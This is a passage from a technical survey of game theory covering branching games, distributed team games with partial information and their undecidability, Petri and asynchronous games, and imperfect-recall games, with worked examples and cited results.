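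A controller may instead want at least one object of a target type to appear. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2015) studies this goal, again with a controller who sees the whole population. Under best play, the probability that a population misses the target is the product of the probabilities for its objects. As with extinction, a choice for one object matters in only one case, here when all the other lines of descent miss the target.

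Strategies are less simple, though. The following is a condensed version of an example from the paper. Treatment X is as before, but Y now turns an object into the target with probability 1/3 and otherwise kills it. If Eve uses X for n generations and then Y on every survivor, she succeeds with these probabilities:

| Generations of X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.402 | 0.429 | 0.449 |

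The probabilities rise towards 1/2, the supremum, but no strategy attains it. Whenever Eve is about to use Y on an object, she can do better by using X first and then Y on both copies. This succeeds with probability 2/3 × (1 − 4/9) = 10/27, compared with 9/27 for using Y immediately. But if she postpones Y forever, she never reaches the target.

Seeing the whole population doesn't help her get closer to 1/2. The strategies in the table depend only on the generation, which she can read from each object's own history. She can even ignore the history. If she chooses X independently for each object with probability 0.99, she succeeds with probability about 0.495. Etessami and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, there is always a fixed randomised choice for each type that comes within ε of the best probability, and they compute one in polynomial time.

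The two goals differ because extra objects make extinction harder for Eve, since each one starts another line that must die out, but give her more chances to reach a target. When she wants to reach a target, she may therefore have a reason to keep breeding objects and delay the attempt. A controller who wants to avoid the target has no such reason, and always has an optimal fixed action for each type.

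### A queen and her workers

If the best probability of reaching a single target is exactly 1, some strategy attains it. For example, suppose Eve can either split an object into two or send it to a lottery, which yields the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills the object. She splits the initial object, then in each generation sends the left copy to the lottery and splits the right one. Each generation gives her a new attempt, so she eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

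In the general version of this strategy, Eve appoints one object as queen, and later one of the queen's children as the new queen. The queen must stay in a position from which the target can be reached with probability 1 and keep producing more than one child. All other objects are workers, and each worker's line of descendants has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the target. Unless the target appears first, the queen produces infinitely many workers, so with probability 1 at least one of their lines reaches it. The strategy also works against an opponent if the players control different types.

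Eve can make sure that there is only one queen without seeing the whole population if the offspring have a birth order and each object's history records it. She can then choose the queen by that order, as Etessami and Martinov (2020) point out in *Qualitative Multi-Objective Reachability for Ordered Branching MDPs*. Without the order, the two copies of an object look alike, as two tokens at Gate do when histories record only vertices. In the lottery example, Eve would then have to treat all objects of a generation alike. In the first generation in which she gives the lottery a positive probability, all the objects might enter it and lose.

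### When there is an opponent

Extinction games can require simpler strategies than single-target games, but they seem harder to solve. When the players control different types in an extinction game, both have optimal fixed actions. Yet deciding whether the value is 1 is at least as hard as computing the value of a one-token stochastic game, for which no polynomial algorithm was known in 2015. For a single target, polynomial algorithms decide whether the value is 0 or 1. That answer depends only on which offspring are possible, whereas the answer for extinction also depends on their exact probabilities. For example, if each object splits in two with probability p and otherwise dies, the population dies out with probability 1 exactly when p is at most 1/2.

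In *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018), both players choose an action for every object simultaneously. They see the whole past but not each other's current choices. The game still has a value for a single target. The player who wants to avoid the target has an optimal strategy that fixes one choice per type, though that choice may have to be random. The player who wants to reach the target may have no optimal strategy, even if the value is 1. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for deciding both whether the value is 1 and whether a strategy attains it.

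The table shows what all these results assume about the view and what they give in return:

| Goal | What a player sees | Is one fixed choice per type optimal? | Does a strategy attain the best probability? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause or prevent extinction, one controller | whole population | yes | yes | polynomial to approximate |
| Extinction, players control different types | whole population | yes, for both | yes | approximation in FNP (a computer can check a proposed answer quickly) |
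| Avoid one target, one controller | whole population | yes | yes | polynomial to approximate |
| Reach one target, one controller | whole population | not always | always if it is 1, otherwise not always | polynomial to approximate |
| One target, players control different types | whole population | yes for the avoider, not always for the other | always for the avoider; for the other, always if it is 1 | polynomial for values 0 and 1; approximation in TFNP (as FNP, with an answer sure to exist) |
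| One target, simultaneous choices | whole past, but not the opponent's current choice | yes for the avoider, not always for the other | always for the avoider, not always for the other | polynomial for values 0 and 1; polynomial space to compare with a fraction |
| Reach k targets in one play, one controller | ancestors and birth order | not always | not always, even if it is 1 | to decide whether 1 is attained or only approached: polynomial for fixed k, exponential in k |

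### Two targets

The last row is the only one in which the controller cannot see the whole population, and seeing it would make a difference there. Etessami and Martinov give an example in which Eve needs both a red and a blue object. She starts with a mother. In each generation, she can have the mother either survive and produce an egg or turn into a blue object, after which there are no more eggs. Each egg turns into a red object with probability 1/2 and otherwise dies.

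If Eve sees only the mother's ancestors, she can wait for n eggs and then choose blue, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. She can get as close to 1 as she likes but never reach it, because whenever she stops, all the eggs might have failed. If she could see the eggs, she would wait until one had turned red, then choose blue and succeed with probability 1.

Etessami and Martinov conjecture that, in general, a controller who sees the whole population and can get the probability for several targets arbitrarily close to 1 can also make it exactly 1. They also prove that deciding whether a controller can attain or approach probability 1 is NP-hard when the number of targets is part of the input. They leave open how to compute or approximate the best probability for several targets when it is below 1.

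In the example with eggs, waiting makes up for almost all of the missing information. Without further chances, the loss can be much larger. Suppose a play splits into two threads. In one, a fair coin toss decides whether an object is red or blue, and in the other, Eve chooses the colour of a second object. She needs both colours. She succeeds with probability 1/2 if she cannot see the result of the toss, and always succeeds if she sees it before choosing.

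With one target, Eve never needs to know what happened in the other threads. If one of them has reached the target, her move no longer matters, and if none has, she wants to reach it in this one. With two targets, Eve should choose red if the other thread is blue and blue if it is red. Her best choice depends on the other thread's colour, as in matching pennies, so seeing that thread helps her when someone else decides its colour.

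## What changes when each subgame has its own player?

If a separate player took over each thread of a branching game and all of them shared Eve's objective, the pure strategies would stay the same. After a split, the threads have no histories in common, so Eve's single function already amounts to a separate function for each thread. The deputies in Mio's picture are such a team.

Research on teams mostly uses other models. *Distributed Games* (Mohalik and Walukiewicz, 2003) describes one in which a fixed number of games run side by side, each with its own player, against an opponent who sees them all. No algorithm can decide whether the team can win in this model, even with pure strategies and no random moves. For branching games, an algorithm can decide the same question by using the automaton of winning strategies.

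### Local games and a common opponent

A distributed game consists of n local games, each with one token on its own graph. Every vertex of local game i belongs either to player i of the team or to Adam, and the two take turns. A position of the whole game lists the current vertices of all n tokens. If one or more team players have the turn, they all move simultaneously and the other tokens do not move. If every token is at one of Adam's vertices, he moves some or all of them, and the rules may allow him only certain combinations of moves. A play is the resulting sequence of positions, and the objective is a set of such sequences.

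Player i sees only the token in local game i. Her view of a play v lists the vertices that this token has visited and leaves out repetitions, so she does not notice how long it waits while the others move. Her strategy σᵢ is a function of this view:

σᵢ(viewᵢ(v)) = the vertex to which player i moves next

The team wins if it has strategies σ₁, …, σₙ that together beat everything Adam can do. Its players cannot talk to each other, so any signal between them has to pass through Adam's moves. Mohalik and Walukiewicz compare this with bridge, where partners inform each other only by how they play.

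A small example of theirs, here with different names, has two local games, East and West. Adam sends each token to Up or Down, and the players then move the tokens to Home or Ditch. The West player has no real choice, because Up leads only to Home and Down only to Ditch. The East player can go to Home or Ditch from either vertex. The team has to finish every round with both tokens at Home or both in Ditch. Whether it can do so depends on the combinations that the rules allow Adam:

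| Where Adam may send the tokens | Can the team win? |
|---|---|
| both to Up or both to Down | yes: the East player goes from Up to Home and from Down to Ditch |
| East to Up, West to Up or Down | no, although a player who saw both tokens could win |
| East to Up, West to Up and Down in turn | yes: the East player alternates too |

Under the first rule, the East player can tell from her own token where the West token is. Under the second rule, her view in the first round is the same whether the West token is at Up or Down, so her strategy makes the same move in both cases, and Adam picks the case in which that move is wrong. Under the third rule, Adam has no choices, so she can work out the whole play by counting her own turns. This takes one bit of memory, while a player with a full view would need none.

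### Two witnesses and one computation

Peterson and Reif studied machines that model team games with incomplete information in *Multiple-person alternation* (1979), and showed that two players against a common opponent are enough to make the outcome undecidable. Pnueli and Rosner proved a similar result in 1990 for programs that communicate through fixed channels. For most arrangements of channels, no algorithm can decide whether any programs meet a given specification.

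In the proof, two players must write out the computation of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape. A configuration is a line of text that records the tape's contents, the machine's reading position and its internal state. Each configuration determines the next. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it ever halts.

In the game, Adam repeatedly asks the players for their next configuration, and they write it one letter per move. He chooses between two schedules without telling them which:

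| Schedule | What the players write at the same time | What the objective requires |
|---|---|---|
| Together | East's kth configuration and West's kth | the two are identical |
| Head start | East's (k+1)th configuration and West's kth, after East has written her first alone | East's is the successor of West's |

Each player must also begin with the machine's starting configuration. The team loses if any player writes a configuration in which the machine has halted, and it wins if Adam departs from his schedule.

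A finite automaton can check the objective because it reads the two players' letters side by side. Each letter of a successor configuration depends only on the letter at the same place in the previous configuration and that letter's neighbours, so the automaton only has to remember a few letters at a time. With a single player, the configurations would come one after the other, and the automaton could not store a long one until the next arrived.

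Waiting leaves no trace in a player's view, so neither player can tell which schedule Adam is using. East's kth configuration is therefore the same text Eₖ under both schedules, and West's is the same text Wₖ. A winning team has to satisfy

E₁ = W₁ = the starting configuration

Eₖ₊₁ = the successor of Wₖ

Wₖ₊₁ = Eₖ₊₁

The second line comes from the head start and the third from the players writing together. By induction, both players write out the real computation. If the machine runs forever, they win by doing this. If it halts, they lose, because they must either write the halting configuration or make a mistake that one of the schedules exposes. The team can therefore win if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide.

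The players could easily cheat if East knew the schedule. West could write the starting configuration every time. East would copy it if they wrote together. If she had a head start, she would write it once and then write its successor every time. All the comparisons would succeed, even though the players would never get beyond the second configuration.

The same game shows that a team may need unlimited memory. If the machine runs forever and keeps using more tape, its configurations grow without limit. A finite automaton that keeps receiving the same request eventually repeats itself, so it cannot write all the configurations. By contrast, in a branching game without random moves, a player who can win a regular objective with a pure strategy can do so with finite memory.

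### Why branching games remain decidable

The information in branching games does not rule out this kind of proof. After a split, neither thread's history determines the other's, just as neither witness knows what the other has seen. Adam's wider view in distributed games does not explain the difference either. When Eve commits to a pure strategy and Nature has no moves, Adam can work out in advance what will happen in every thread, so he can coordinate his moves without seeing the threads.

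The objectives do differ in what an automaton can compare. In a distributed game, the play is a single sequence of positions, so an automaton reads East's letter and West's letter in the same step. In a branching game, a tree automaton checks each thread separately, so it cannot check whether two threads carry the same text or compare numbers counted out in separate threads.

We can test this explanation by changing only the objective. Suppose a branching game splits into an East thread and a West thread, Adam makes requests and Eve writes letters in both, and the objective can compare the two threads letter by letter at equal depth. Adam can insert pauses wherever he likes. Eve sees a pause in the history of the thread where it occurs, but she cannot tell whether the other thread has paused too. By the same induction, she must then write out the computation, so the winner would be undecidable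 for pure strategies even without Nature.

Moving the threads closer together does not overcome the limits of a tree automaton. In the number-picking game, the two answers for each number are next to each other in the tree, so the automaton can compare them. But both answers branch off the same main thread and share almost their entire history. A request Adam makes on the main thread is visible at both of the next answers, while one he makes in a side thread is invisible at all later answers. He therefore cannot keep one witness informed and the other ignorant over many rounds. That would require the threads to separate early, and the automaton could then no longer compare them step by step.

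The joint objective is only part of the explanation. Mohalik and Walukiewicz report that giving each process a separate goal makes only slightly more channel arrangements decidable. When processes can send each other signals, the rules of movement can replace the objective as the means of comparing histories. Suppose we remove both connections, so that Adam moves freely in each local game and the objective combines regular conditions about single local games with "and", "or" and "not". We can then put each local game in its own thread of a branching game and use the automaton of winning strategies to decide whether the team can win. So undecidability requires some way to compare two private histories step by step, which can be part of either the rules or the objective.

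### Players ranked by what they know

The trick that works when East knows the schedule suggests an easier class of games, in which the team's players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, call these games hierarchical and give an algorithm that decides whether the team can win. They also state that whenever the players' viewing rights don't allow such a ranking, some game with those rights is undecidable.

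In *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard define the ranking by what the players observe: player i ranks above player j if any two positions that look the same to i also look the same to j. The method they describe first solves the game as if the best-informed player made all the moves. It then goes down the ranking and discards solutions in which a player's moves depend on something she cannot see. If any solution is left, there is one in which every player needs only finite memory.

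The running time grows extremely fast with the number of ranks. For k players, Peterson, Reif and Azhar, in *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, give a time bound of k + 1 exponentials stacked on top of each other and prove that such growth can occur. Starting from 3, repeatedly raising 2 to the power of the last result gives 8, then 256, then a number with 78 digits. Reif and Peterson's algorithm counts players with the same view as one player and does not count players who see everything their opponents see. If the whole team has a full view, the time bound is a single exponential.

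Berwanger and colleagues relax the ranking in three ways without losing decidability:

- A player may work out what a lower-ranked player sees from memory instead of observing it directly.
- The ranking may change during play, for example when a poorly informed player receives a message that puts her ahead of the others.
- The ranking may break down for a while, as long as it always returns and every player can see the features of the play on which the objective depends.

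Limiting the players' memory also makes the problem decidable. Reif and Peterson give an algorithm for strategies that depend only on the last m positions a player has seen. In *A Game-theoretic Approach for Synthesizing Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems* (2010), Cheng, Ruess and colleagues allow only positional strategies, which makes the search NP-complete. In one of their examples, a process reads a sensor and sends the value to another process, but the network may lose one message every 100 milliseconds. The team's moves are small additions to the two programs, such as resending the message, and Adam decides when a message gets lost. The team wins if both processes output the same value. A positional search can miss a winning strategy that needs memory, but Cheng and colleagues consider it practical because the additions to the programs can store information.

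### Players who share their histories when they meet

In distributed games, the players never share information. Other models let players exchange everything they know whenever they take part in the same action. A player then knows her own history and everything the players she met knew at the time, including what they had learned from others. This information is called her causal past.

*Petri Games* (Finkbeiner and Olderog, 2014) represents players as tokens in a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and a single transition can move several tokens at once. Players that go through a transition together learn each other's histories. In the paper's example, a burglar breaks into a building at one of two locations, A or B, and the alarms at both must report the right one. If the burglar chooses A and the alarm there reports without contacting the other, the alarm at B cannot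 tell whether there has been a break-in at A. A winning strategy is for the alarm that detects the burglar to contact the other before either reports.

Deciding whether the team can avoid a bad place is EXPTIME-complete when the environment has one token and the team has a fixed number. That is no harder than many games with full information. The environment is the only source of new information, and the team's players can pass all of it on.

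This advantage can disappear if the objective refers to the positions of all the tokens at once. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) proves that the problem is still decidable with one environment token if the objective only forbids certain joint positions. It becomes undecidable, even with two tokens for the team, if the objective also designates some joint positions as good. The objective can then force independent moves into a particular order, which recreates the common clock used in Pnueli and Rosner's proof.

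### Six processes

Gimbert (2022) proved in *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory Are Undecidable* that the problem is undecidable even with purely local goals, a question that had been open for almost two decades. The game uses an asynchronous automaton, a group of finite automata called processes that run at their own pace and meet in shared actions. The environment controls some of the actions. Each process decides which of the other actions to allow based on its causal past, and such an action can take place only if every process involved allows it. The team wins if every process is certain to stop in a final state.

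An example of Gimbert's shows why it can help for a process to allow several actions at once. The environment gives the left process a or b, and the left process must then take the matching action, A or B, jointly with the right process. The right process cannot see which letter the environment chose. If it allows only B, the environment can keep choosing a, and the left process never finishes. If it allows both A and B, the left process picks the correct one, and the right process learns the letter from the shared action.

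The undecidability proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each tile in this puzzle has one word at the top and one at the bottom, and the task is to lay tiles in a row, repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom lines spell the same text. No algorithm can decide whether a given set of tiles has a solution. Gimbert turns this puzzle into a problem of colouring the cells of a rectangular grid, with rules for the first cell, the last cell and every pair of neighbouring cells.

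The six processes claim to have a valid colouring. Three of them count columns by meeting in pairs in a fixed order, and the other three count rows in the same way. At any time, the environment may stop one process from each group and ask them for the colour of the cell given by their counts. It may also question another such pair in parallel, and neither pair knows that the other is being questioned. The team loses if the pairs give different colours for the same cell, or forbidden colours for neighbouring cells.

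The questioning resembles checking a computation with two schedules, except that a process cannot keep counting once it has stopped to answer. To link one cell to the next, the proof moves from one pair of processes to a second, then to a third, then back to the first. Any two successive questions in this chain can occur in the same play, but all four cannot, which is why each group has three processes. Each process has a local goal, and the comparison is built into the rules: when all six processes meet at the end, their answers determine whether they can enter losing states.

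Gimbert had already shown in 2017 that the problem is decidable for four processes. When two of them meet, they learn each other's exact state, so they are uncertain only about the other two. This limits how long a winning strategy has to be. Gimbert left the case of five processes open. *(Un)Decidability Bounds of the Synthesis Problem for Petri Games* (2023) gives an algorithm for Petri games with up to four players who aim to avoid bad joint positions. With two players, the problem is NP-complete.

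### One process present at every decision

In Gimbert's game, the processes control which actions can happen. In *Non-deterministic asynchronous automata games and their undecidability* (Adsul and Jain, 2024), a scheduler picks the actions, and the processes that take part in an action pool their causal pasts and choose its result. This model is equally hard. We can add a step before each of Gimbert's actions in which every process chooses the set of actions it will allow, so an algorithm for Adsul and Jain's games would also solve Gimbert's.

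Their paper includes a game in which the order of events matters but neither process can see it. The scheduler asks processes Q and R, once each, to choose 1 or 2. Three situations are unsafe:

- Q has chosen 1 and R has not yet chosen.
- R has chosen 2 and Q has not yet chosen.
- Q has chosen 2 and R has chosen 1.

Q has to choose 2 because it might be first, and R has to choose 1 for the same reason. Together, these choices are unsafe. If the processes could see each other, the second one could copy the first one's number and the team would win.

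The difficulty disappears if one process takes part in every decision. Adsul and Jain (2025), in *Distributed Games with a Central Decision Maker*, study games in which every action with more than one possible result involves the same process. The other processes can still act together without it, but those actions have only one possible result. For example, an organisation's committees might hold routine meetings at any time but make decisions only when its head is present.

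In one of their games, the scheduler gives processes 2 and 3 a common letter, a or b. Process 1 later meets process 2 and has to choose the same letter. By then, the state of process 2 no longer shows the letter, but its history does, so process 1 can choose correctly. The current states alone would not be enough, so the team needs memory even though the goal is only to avoid unsafe positions.

Adsul and Jain prove that the team can win such a game exactly when a single player with a full view could. This holds both for avoiding unsafe joint positions and for a parity condition on the central process. To use the full-view player's strategy, the central process treats events outside its causal past as if they had not happened yet and makes the choice that player would make. The choice is safe because the scheduler could have delayed those events. They involve no decisions, so they lead to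 the same position whether they come before or after the choice.

The problem is EXPTIME-complete for both objectives, and finite memory is always enough. Each process stores the most recent joint position it knows of, and processes update this record when they meet. This memory is exponential in the number of processes, which is sometimes unavoidable. In one family of games with n + 1 processes, the central process needs at least 2ⁿ memory states. The proof of this bound adapts the lower bound for one-token games in which Eve has to visit several targets.

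Different processes may even make the decisions, as long as any two actions that involve a choice share a process. All decisions then fall into a single causal order, and the algorithm still works. The problem is undecidable with two decision makers who can act independently. Adsul and Jain left this case open in 2024 and settled it a year later with a game for fourteen processes, based on Gimbert's colouring puzzle.

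## How hard are finite games in which one side's knowledge is split?

If a game must end after a fixed number of moves, each side has only finitely many pure strategies, so such team games are decidable. But trying every strategy can take far too long, so game theorists have looked for faster methods. They usually draw the game as a tree of everything that could happen. The branches of a game tree are alternatives, and each play follows a single path through them, whereas in a branching play all the threads happen.

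An information set is a group of positions in the game tree where the same player moves and cannot tell the positions apart, so the player must make the same choice at all of them. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) gives the example of Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one of three cards and then bet. A player with the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so the two positions belong to one information set. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards in each of two betting situations.

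We turn a finite branching game into a game tree by listing all possible own histories, shorter ones first, and giving each a turn. We skip any history that has not arisen in the play. The order among threads makes no difference. Each own history at which a player moves becomes one information set. If Eve owns East and West and East comes first, her information set at West contains two positions, one for each move she could have made at East.

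### One player or a whole team

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated bridge as a game between two players, each made up of two people who hold different hands. The player "North–South" sees North's cards when bidding as North but no longer knows them when bidding as South. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan use this view in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) to model the bidding as a game between two players with imperfect recall.

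*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the translation works in both directions. A team becomes one player when a single coordinator owns all the members' information sets. A player becomes a team when each information set is given to a different member and the payoff is divided equally among them. In a finite branching game, Eve becomes a team with one member for each own history at which she moves.

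The members have to choose their strategies together. Suppose two members each choose Home or Ditch, and the team earns 2 if both choose Home, 1 if both choose Ditch, and 0 otherwise. If both choose Ditch, neither can improve the result by switching alone, but they would double it by switching together.

The translation also needs care if a player can meet the same information set twice in one play. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, describe a game in which a single player chooses left or right three times and cannot tell which choice is the first, second or third. Three lefts cost 2, three rights cost 1, and any other sequence costs nothing. If the player goes left with probability p each time, the expected payoff is

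−2p³ − (1 − p)³

The best p is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which gives a payoff of about −0.34. Three team members, one for each choice, could agree on left, right, left and lose nothing. A single member who makes all three choices is as forgetful as the original player. Carminati and colleagues exclude such games by assuming that players always know how many moves have been made. Finite branching games avoid this problem because a token's history grows with every step.

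### With and without a joint plan

A team can draw a joint plan at random before play, with one move for every information set, and each member then follows their part. This is a mixed strategy of the corresponding single player. If the members toss their own coins instead, the result is a behavioural strategy. Let u be the team's expected payoff. The best payoffs that the team can guarantee are

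with a joint plan: max over mixed μ of min over Adam's replies τ of u(μ, τ)

with separate coins: max over behavioural β of min over Adam's replies τ of u(β, τ)

The difference matters in a signalling game that Carminati and colleagues describe. Nature picks a bit with a fair coin. One member of Eve's team, the sender, sees the bit and publicly announces 0 or 1. The sender's partner and Adam then guess the bit, without seeing each other's guess. The team wins if the partner is right and Adam is wrong, so the sender has to inform the partner without informing Adam.

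With a joint plan, the sender and the partner can toss a coin before the game. If it lands heads, the sender tells the truth and the partner repeats the announcement. If it lands tails, the sender lies and the partner guesses the opposite. The partner is always right, but Adam learns nothing because he does not know how the coin landed. The team therefore wins with probability 1/2. It cannot guarantee more, because Adam can guess at random.

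With separate coins, the announcement is useless. Suppose that, after some announcement, the bit is 1 with probability r and the partner guesses 1 with probability g. The team wins with probability

- rg, if Adam guesses 0
- (1 − r)(1 − g), if Adam guesses 1

As in the four-thread game, at least one of these numbers is at most 1/4. Adam knows the team's strategies, so he can make the guess that gives the smaller number. The team can guarantee 1/4 if the sender's announcement is random and the partner tosses a fair coin. The paper uses payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which makes the two guarantees 0 and −1/2.

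Information sets allow kinds of forgetting that are impossible when a strategy depends on a token's own full history. Eve, treated as a single player, still knows the announcement when she guesses but has forgotten the bit that came before it. In a branching game, a token's history that contains the announcement also contains everything that led up to it.

### The cost of forgetting

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that a computer can find optimal behavioural strategies for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The usual method describes a strategy by the probability that the player makes each sequence of her own moves. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probability of the sequence leading there is divided among the available moves. The first player in Kuhn poker needs only 13 of these probabilities,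 including the initial 1, although she has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so linear programming can find the optimal ones.

This method fails without perfect recall, because several sequences of the player's own moves can lead to the same information set. The following table shows how hard it then is to decide whether Eve can guarantee a given payoff, provided that nobody meets an information set twice in one play:

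| Who has imperfect recall | With a joint plan | With separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Eve, who plays only against Nature | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Eve, who plays against Adam | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Eve and Adam | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in Δ₂ᵖ if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it using a solver for NP problems. It is in Σ₂ᵖ if such an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. For separate coins, the proof is a strategy for Eve, and the algorithm has to check that no reply by Adam's team beats that strategy. Carminati and colleagues proved the two results in the last row, which hold even if each team has a fixed number of members and Nature never moves.

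With only one player, chance makes the problem hard. If Nature has no moves, a pure strategy leads to a single end of the game, so Eve can look for the best end whose path never requires two different moves at the same information set. Hansen and colleagues note that this takes linear time. When Nature moves, a strategy has to do well on many paths at once, and a move that helps on one may hurt on another.

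Hansen and colleagues found a similar contrast for two players with perfect recall. Finding the best payoff a pure strategy can guarantee takes linear time if the game has no chance moves, but is NP-hard if it does. If a player can reach the same information set more than once during play, finding the best payoff a behavioural strategy can guarantee is NP-hard even in a one-player game without chance moves.

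### Tracking what the team knows in common

To compute the best joint plan, Carminati and colleagues replace the team with a coordinator who has perfect recall but knows only what all its members know in common. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Link two positions at the same depth if some information set of the team contains both, or contains a later position from each. The team may be unable to tell linked positions apart, now or later.
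2. Start with a belief that contains only the first position of the game. A belief is the set of positions that the coordinator considers possible.
3. Let the coordinator issue a prescription, which names one move for every information set that overlaps the belief.
4. Find all the positions that could come next. If a team member moves, include only the prescribed moves. If Adam or Nature moves, include every possible move.
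5. Divide these positions into groups connected by links. The coordinator learns which group contains the true position, and that group is the new belief.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the game ends.

In the signalling game, the coordinator's belief after Nature's move contains both bits. The coordinator can give the sender one of four prescriptions: tell the truth, lie, always announce 0, or always announce 1. If the coordinator prescribes lying and then hears "1", only the position with bit 0 remains, so it tells the partner to guess 0. If it had prescribed "always announce 1", hearing "1" would leave both bits possible. The optimal joint plan chooses between truth and lying with equal probability.

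The members draw one of the coordinator's pure strategies before play, and each works out what the coordinator would tell them to do, so no coordinator has to be present during the game.

The new game has perfect recall, so standard methods can solve it, but its tree may be enormous. If the original game has depth d and at most b moves at a position, the new tree may have up to b^(d(2k + 1)) nodes, where k measures how much the members' knowledge differs. At any point in the game, the team's common knowledge leaves certain positions open, and each member has a latest information set at each of those positions. The number k is the most different information sets that can occur among them at any one point. In the signalling game, k is 3, because the sets counted are the sender's two information sets and one of the partner's.

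The coordinator's best continuation depends only on the current belief, so Carminati and colleagues merge all decision points with the same belief. Each team's graph then has at most N(b + 1)^(k + 1) edges, where N is the number of nodes in the original tree. In eight-card Kuhn poker with a team of two against one player, the original tree has 8,401 nodes, the coordinator's game tree about 618 million, and the team's graph about 1.8 million.

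An older method, column generation, starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly adds a best reply to the opponent's current strategy. These are the times that the two methods needed to come within 0.001 of an equilibrium, including preparation, when two players teamed up against a third:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | k | Belief graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
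| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 0.9 seconds |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 86 seconds | over 3 hours |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | over 6 hours |

The belief graph works well when the members know nearly the same things, even if the game is large, but badly in Kuhn poker with many cards, where each member could hold any card.

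Carminati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to k alone, assuming none can do so for the problem of finding k mutually linked vertices in a graph.

### Separate coins as polynomials

The belief graph finds joint plans, so it does not help a team whose members must randomise separately. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) treats this case as a polynomial optimisation problem. Each possible play contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the moves along it, so the expected payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities.

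To prove that no strategy earns more than some number t, we can write t minus the payoff as an expression that cannot be negative. In the game with three indistinguishable choices, t = 4√2 − 6 works, because

t + 2p³ + (1 − p)³ = (p − √2 + 1)² × (p + 1 + 2√2)

The first factor is a square and the second is positive, since p is a probability. The right side is 0 when p = √2 − 1, so that strategy attains the bound.

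A computer can search for proofs of this kind, using squares of polynomials up to a chosen degree, by solving a convex optimisation problem. If the bound is too high, it repeats the search with a higher degree. Zheng and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the best payoff in every one-player game as the degree rises. If the player has ℓ information sets and never meets the same one twice in a play, a version of the method is exact by level ℓ + 1, where level d allows polynomials of degree up to 2d.

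Computing time grows quickly with the number of information sets, as expected for an NP-hard problem. In tests on random polynomials of degree 4 with three moves per information set, the average time was 0.02 seconds for two information sets, 3.7 seconds for six and about 44 minutes for nine. A simple method that repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to improve the payoff took 0.25 seconds for six information sets, but missed the best payoff from 27% of its starting points.

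With two opposing sides, the method searches for a behavioural equilibrium, a pair of behavioural strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. The four-thread game has none, because Eve can guarantee at most 1/4 and Adam can hold her to no less than 3/4. Zheng and colleagues give a procedure that either finds an equilibrium or proves that none exists, but they give no explicit bound on the level it needs.

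### What better information is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that designers can build AI agents that deliberately give up information, and Zheng and colleagues mention agents that protect privacy. A designer who doesn't yet know the exact payoffs may want to know how much worse an agent could do without the information it gives up.

Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, study this question for a single player who never meets an information set twice in a play. They define the value of the extra information as the largest possible ratio, over all non-negative payoffs, of the best expected payoff with the information to the best without it. For example, suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer earns 1 for buying a good car or refusing a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The buyer can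 expect 1/2 without an inspection and always earns 1 with one. The ratio is 2, and no other non-negative payoffs make it larger, so the value of the inspection is 2.

In general, the value of the extra information can be calculated from graphs, one for each pure strategy of the better-informed player. Each graph has a vertex for every outcome the strategy can reach, and a link between two outcomes if they require different moves at the same original information set. Without the extra information, a pure strategy can reach only outcomes with no links between them. The graph's fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight its vertices can have if no such unlinked group has a total above 1. The value of the information is the largest fractional chromatic number among these graphs.

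If the player has perfect recall and the extra information reveals everything, the value of that information is always a whole number, but the value of restoring forgotten information can be a fraction. Suppose Nature picks one of five doors arranged in a ring. Eve sees the door, forgets it, and must then answer two questions, one about each pair of neighbouring doors that includes it. The two doors of a pair require opposite answers. Whatever answers Eve fixes in advance, she cannot succeed for two neighbouring doors, so she succeeds for at most two of the five. If she remembered the door, she would always succeed. With a payoff of 1 for success, remembering raises her best payoff from 2/5 to 1, a ratio of 5/2. Berker and colleagues show that this is the largest ratio for the game.

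Deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given number is NP-complete for a player with perfect recall. The same problem for the value of restoring recall is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking a proposed strategy requires computing the fractional chromatic number of an arbitrary graph. The value of perfect information can be computed in polynomial time if no information set has more than a fixed number of positions.

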